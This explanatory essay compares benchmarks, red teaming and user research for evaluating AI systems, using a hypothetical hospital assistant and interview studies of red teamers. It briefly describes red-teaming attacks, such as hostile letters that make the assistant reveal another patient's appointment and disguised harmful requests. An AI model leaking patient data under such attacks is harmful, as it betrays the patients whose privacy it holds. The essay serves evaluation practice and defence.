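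The teams have to keep their samples separate. Suppose the assistant fails on 100 of the hospital's 2,000 symptom descriptions and on 30 of 50 letters written by attackers. Pooling the results gives a failure rate of 6.3%. If the testers then write another 150 letters and the assistant fails on 60% of those too, the pooled rate rises to 10%, although the assistant has not changed. Singh and colleagues warn against assuming that red-teaming data show how often a model breaks its rules in normal use. But the teams can share everything else, including the version under test, the invented patients and the logs. Testing different versions in different months makes their results needlessly harder to compare.

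Evaluators report only an average or only a worst case mostly out of habit. Suppose the 2,000 descriptions cover 20 symptoms equally, and the assistant scores 97% on each of 19 symptoms and 57% on the last. One overnight run provides both the 95% average and the 57% worst case, as long as someone keeps the individual results. But the worst score across 20 symptoms doesn't show the worst an attacker could do, and no summary of the assistant's replies shows how patients understand them, so the hospital needs to study each of those separately.

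Arguments about proof often arise because people apply their own standard to someone else's claim. A security tester who has repeatedly made the assistant reveal another patient's appointment has proved that it can happen. A statistician would ask how often it happens. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example", because people push back. He said colleagues then look for similar cases, check whether they fit a known risk and eventually measure it. That is sensible if the question is how common a fault is, but a manager who dismisses a leaked appointment as one case in 50,000 hasn't refuted the tester's claim that it can happen. A user researcher who concludes from three confused patients that most patients are confused makes the opposite mistake.

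Evaluators can't easily resolve disagreements about what counts as a failure. Everyone agrees that a hospital's assistant must not leak appointments, but two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it treats older patients fairly. More examples won't settle this, because the two are applying different values. The hospital has to write down which standard it will use and who chose it.

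The traditions conflict over what to publish, though often only temporarily. Benchmark designers publish questions so that others can check their scores, while security testers withhold an attack so that nobody can use it before the flaw is fixed. Computer security has a partial solution called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw warns the system's owner and gives them time to fix it before telling the public. This works less well for language models, whose flaws rarely have a definitive fix. User researchers have a more lasting reason for secrecy because they promise participants privacy, but they can still publish the patterns they find without the transcripts.

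Confidentiality agreements are harder to defend. Some contractors told Singh and colleagues that they had avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them, because they might later want to speak about it publicly without breaking their agreement. Compulsory publication could also backfire, since some organisations have taken machines offline before a security test to avoid an embarrassing result.

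The difference in speed is unavoidable, because a study of what patients do over a month takes at least a month. Burden and colleagues think this slow pace is one reason studies of real-world impact are rare, since AI changes faster than researchers can finish them. But slow studies often remain useful after the model changes, because they reveal something about people that stays true. Patients who believe a nurse reads their messages will probably still believe it after the next update. The hospital can rerun its benchmark after every update and repeat the field test once a year, or whenever it changes something patients see.

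### The dispute over words

Developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a model is safe to release. Burden and colleagues point out that companies buying AI use the same term for tests of whether the system can take over a task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying its risks.

Practitioners disagree most about the term "red teaming". Some of those in Singh and colleagues' study want to reserve it for exercises that test a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. One with a background in cybersecurity said that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checking they should have done anyway, whereas "red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered". Others treat the definition as unsettled and include people who use social media to share ways of making chatbots misbehave. OpenAI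 acknowledged the confusion in its documentation for GPT-4, then called all its testers red teamers "for simplicity".

Singh and colleagues see part of this as a struggle over professional territory. But the choice of term can also affect the testing. An industry practitioner disliked calling tests for harmful content "red teaming" because "it does cast our users as the adversary". A tester who thinks like an attacker may try many ways to disguise a dangerous request but never type what an exhausted parent would ask about a feverish baby.

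Khlaaf's distinction between safety (protecting the world from the system) and security (protecting the system from the world) is worth keeping because the two can conflict. Suppose a hospital locks any account that sends ten messages in a minute, to stop automated attacks. A woman whose husband has collapsed may well send ten fragments in a minute, and the lock would shut her out. If a report said only that the lock "improves safety", the hospital's board might never ask about her.

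Teams can work together while keeping their terms distinct. The hospital can avoid most of the dispute by specifying the scope of each exercise in its contracts instead of using the labels.

### How organisations keep the methods apart

Even evaluators who agree on terminology may work in organisations that discourage them from combining methods. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it, two of them in a pilot. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, a product manager and five university researchers. The 15 main interviews averaged 46 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts. Most participants were young, more than half had less than a year's red teaming experience, and only two were women.

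Eleven participants said that red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework. One team testing an AI weather forecasting system found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its data. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the engineers defending it could not repair it. Managers had at first liked the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but later they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. At another company, a tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders ought to win.

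Most practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study nevertheless thought red teaming works best late, after other assessments and before release, when the product and its uses are clear. The two findings are compatible. The hospital can see how the model, the calendar and the letter reader behave together only once the assistant is finished, but it should ask earlier whether the calendar account needs access to every patient.

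Red teamers often lack the standing to insist on a redesign. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman said that managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most companies offered testers no formal psychological support.

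Regulation can encourage companies to do only the minimum. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least", because regulators would then probably leave it alone. Some testers worked mainly from lists of banned terms, one of which had four or five thousand entries. A team can work through such a list without checking whether the system misleads anyone.

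Few of the testers used any user research. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers such as "teenagers" or "consumers". One company did recruit users, but it chose aggressive ones to serve as extra attackers. Another asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot presented the questionnaires, which the psychologists apparently had not expected. A hospital could make the same mistake by asking its doctors how patients will read a reply. Red teamers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also rarely considered who the user was.

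The study by Ren and colleagues is better evidence of how these pressures work than of how common they are. They found participants through social networks and personal contacts, several of the most striking stories each come from one person, and the managers in those stories did not give their side. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and adding user research to it. Both seem sensible, but they did not test whether either leads to safer products.

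Findings can also get lost after testing. Companies rarely told the outside testers in Singh and colleagues' study what they had done with the results. One participant who trained models said that the people who know how to reduce a harm work far from the people with the power to do it. She could change a model's training data but not how customers used the model. The hospital, as one of those customers, sees which patients misunderstand the assistant but cannot retrain the model, so it needs someone at the supplier who will read its user research as well as its security reports.

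### Objections to combining methods

Cost is the most obvious objection. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red teams only major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. The usual reply is that not every change needs every method, and that a second method may find faults that more of the first would miss. This reply fails when the budget is small, because each method takes time to set up. Suppose a clinic has the budget for 20 days of work, and each method takes four days to prepare. One method leaves 16 days for testing, two leave 12, and four leave 4. The clinic might do better to pay for one thorough security assessment, limit what its assistant may do, and admit that it has done no user research with its patients.

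Specialists also fear that combining methods will dilute their expertise. An expert on AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues that companies recruit red teamers with no training in testing, and that hardly anyone asks whether the red teamers' results are valid. The complaint has some basis. In Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise, some of the crowdworkers saved time by using a template to ask for an insult about one group after another, without considering whether the attack was useful.

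In a combined evaluation, specialists can each do their own work and meet to plan it and discuss the results. People without technical training also notice things that specialists miss. At a public event, a student from a small town in India asked a model about the town and got only a general answer, which exposed a gap in the model's knowledge. The harder problem is that somebody has to judge all the reports. A manager who can't tell a careful security assessment from a careless one may give both the same weight, and a user researcher at the meeting probably can't tell them apart either.

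User researchers worry instead that their findings will be kept only as scores. Singh and colleagues compare public red teaming to the button for reporting social media posts, because both reduce people's concerns to labels in a dataset. For example, a patient might say that an AI assistant made her feel she was wasting the doctor's time, so she cancelled her appointment. An annotator with ten labels to choose from might pick "tone", and anyone who later counted the labels would see a minor complaint about style.

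Keeping her account attached to the label prevents this loss, but it doesn't guarantee anyone will act on it. The practitioner who warned against making policy on one example also said that whatever a company measures first gets attention first, while other problems wait. So her account may stay in an appendix unless the board has agreed beforehand that a single account like hers can start an investigation.

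The most dangerous result of combining methods might be a report with four reassuring sections, each based on a weak test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a certain serious fault, and each of four tests would detect it 30% of the time, with no false alarms. If all four find nothing and their misses are independent, the chance of the fault falls to 5.7%. If they would all miss it in the same circumstances, the chance falls only to 15%, the same as after one test. A single test that detects the fault 90% of the time would lower the chance to 2.4% if it found nothing.

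Each team can reduce the danger by reporting which faults its test could have found and how likely the test was to find them. But nobody can estimate the chance of finding a fault that nobody has imagined. Singh and colleagues quote a 1972 US study of computer security, which concluded that when an attack team finds nothing, the system's security is "unknown".

### Who could hold the combined evidence

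Someone has to keep all the reports, but the traditions disagree about who is independent enough to do it. Auditors are supposed to have no conflict of interest with the organisation they examine. Red teamers aim to improve their client's system, so Singh and colleagues describe red teamers' independence as a state of mind in which they think freely even while working for the client. Employees find it difficult to think freely when a boss has hinted at what the result should be.

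Outside contractors depend on the developer for their fee. An AI policy expert suggested to Singh and colleagues that governments and charitable foundations pay red teamers instead. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but the red teamers would still need access to unreleased versions, logs and interview transcripts, and companies would have little reason to grant it voluntarily.

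The hospital could start more simply by giving the job to a patient safety officer who reports to the board and not to the team that built the assistant. The officer would keep one list of findings from all the methods, recording for each finding the version tested, the evidence, who decided what to do about it, and why. The officer would also tell the testers what happened to their findings, so they could check the repairs and object if the hospital had misunderstood a finding.
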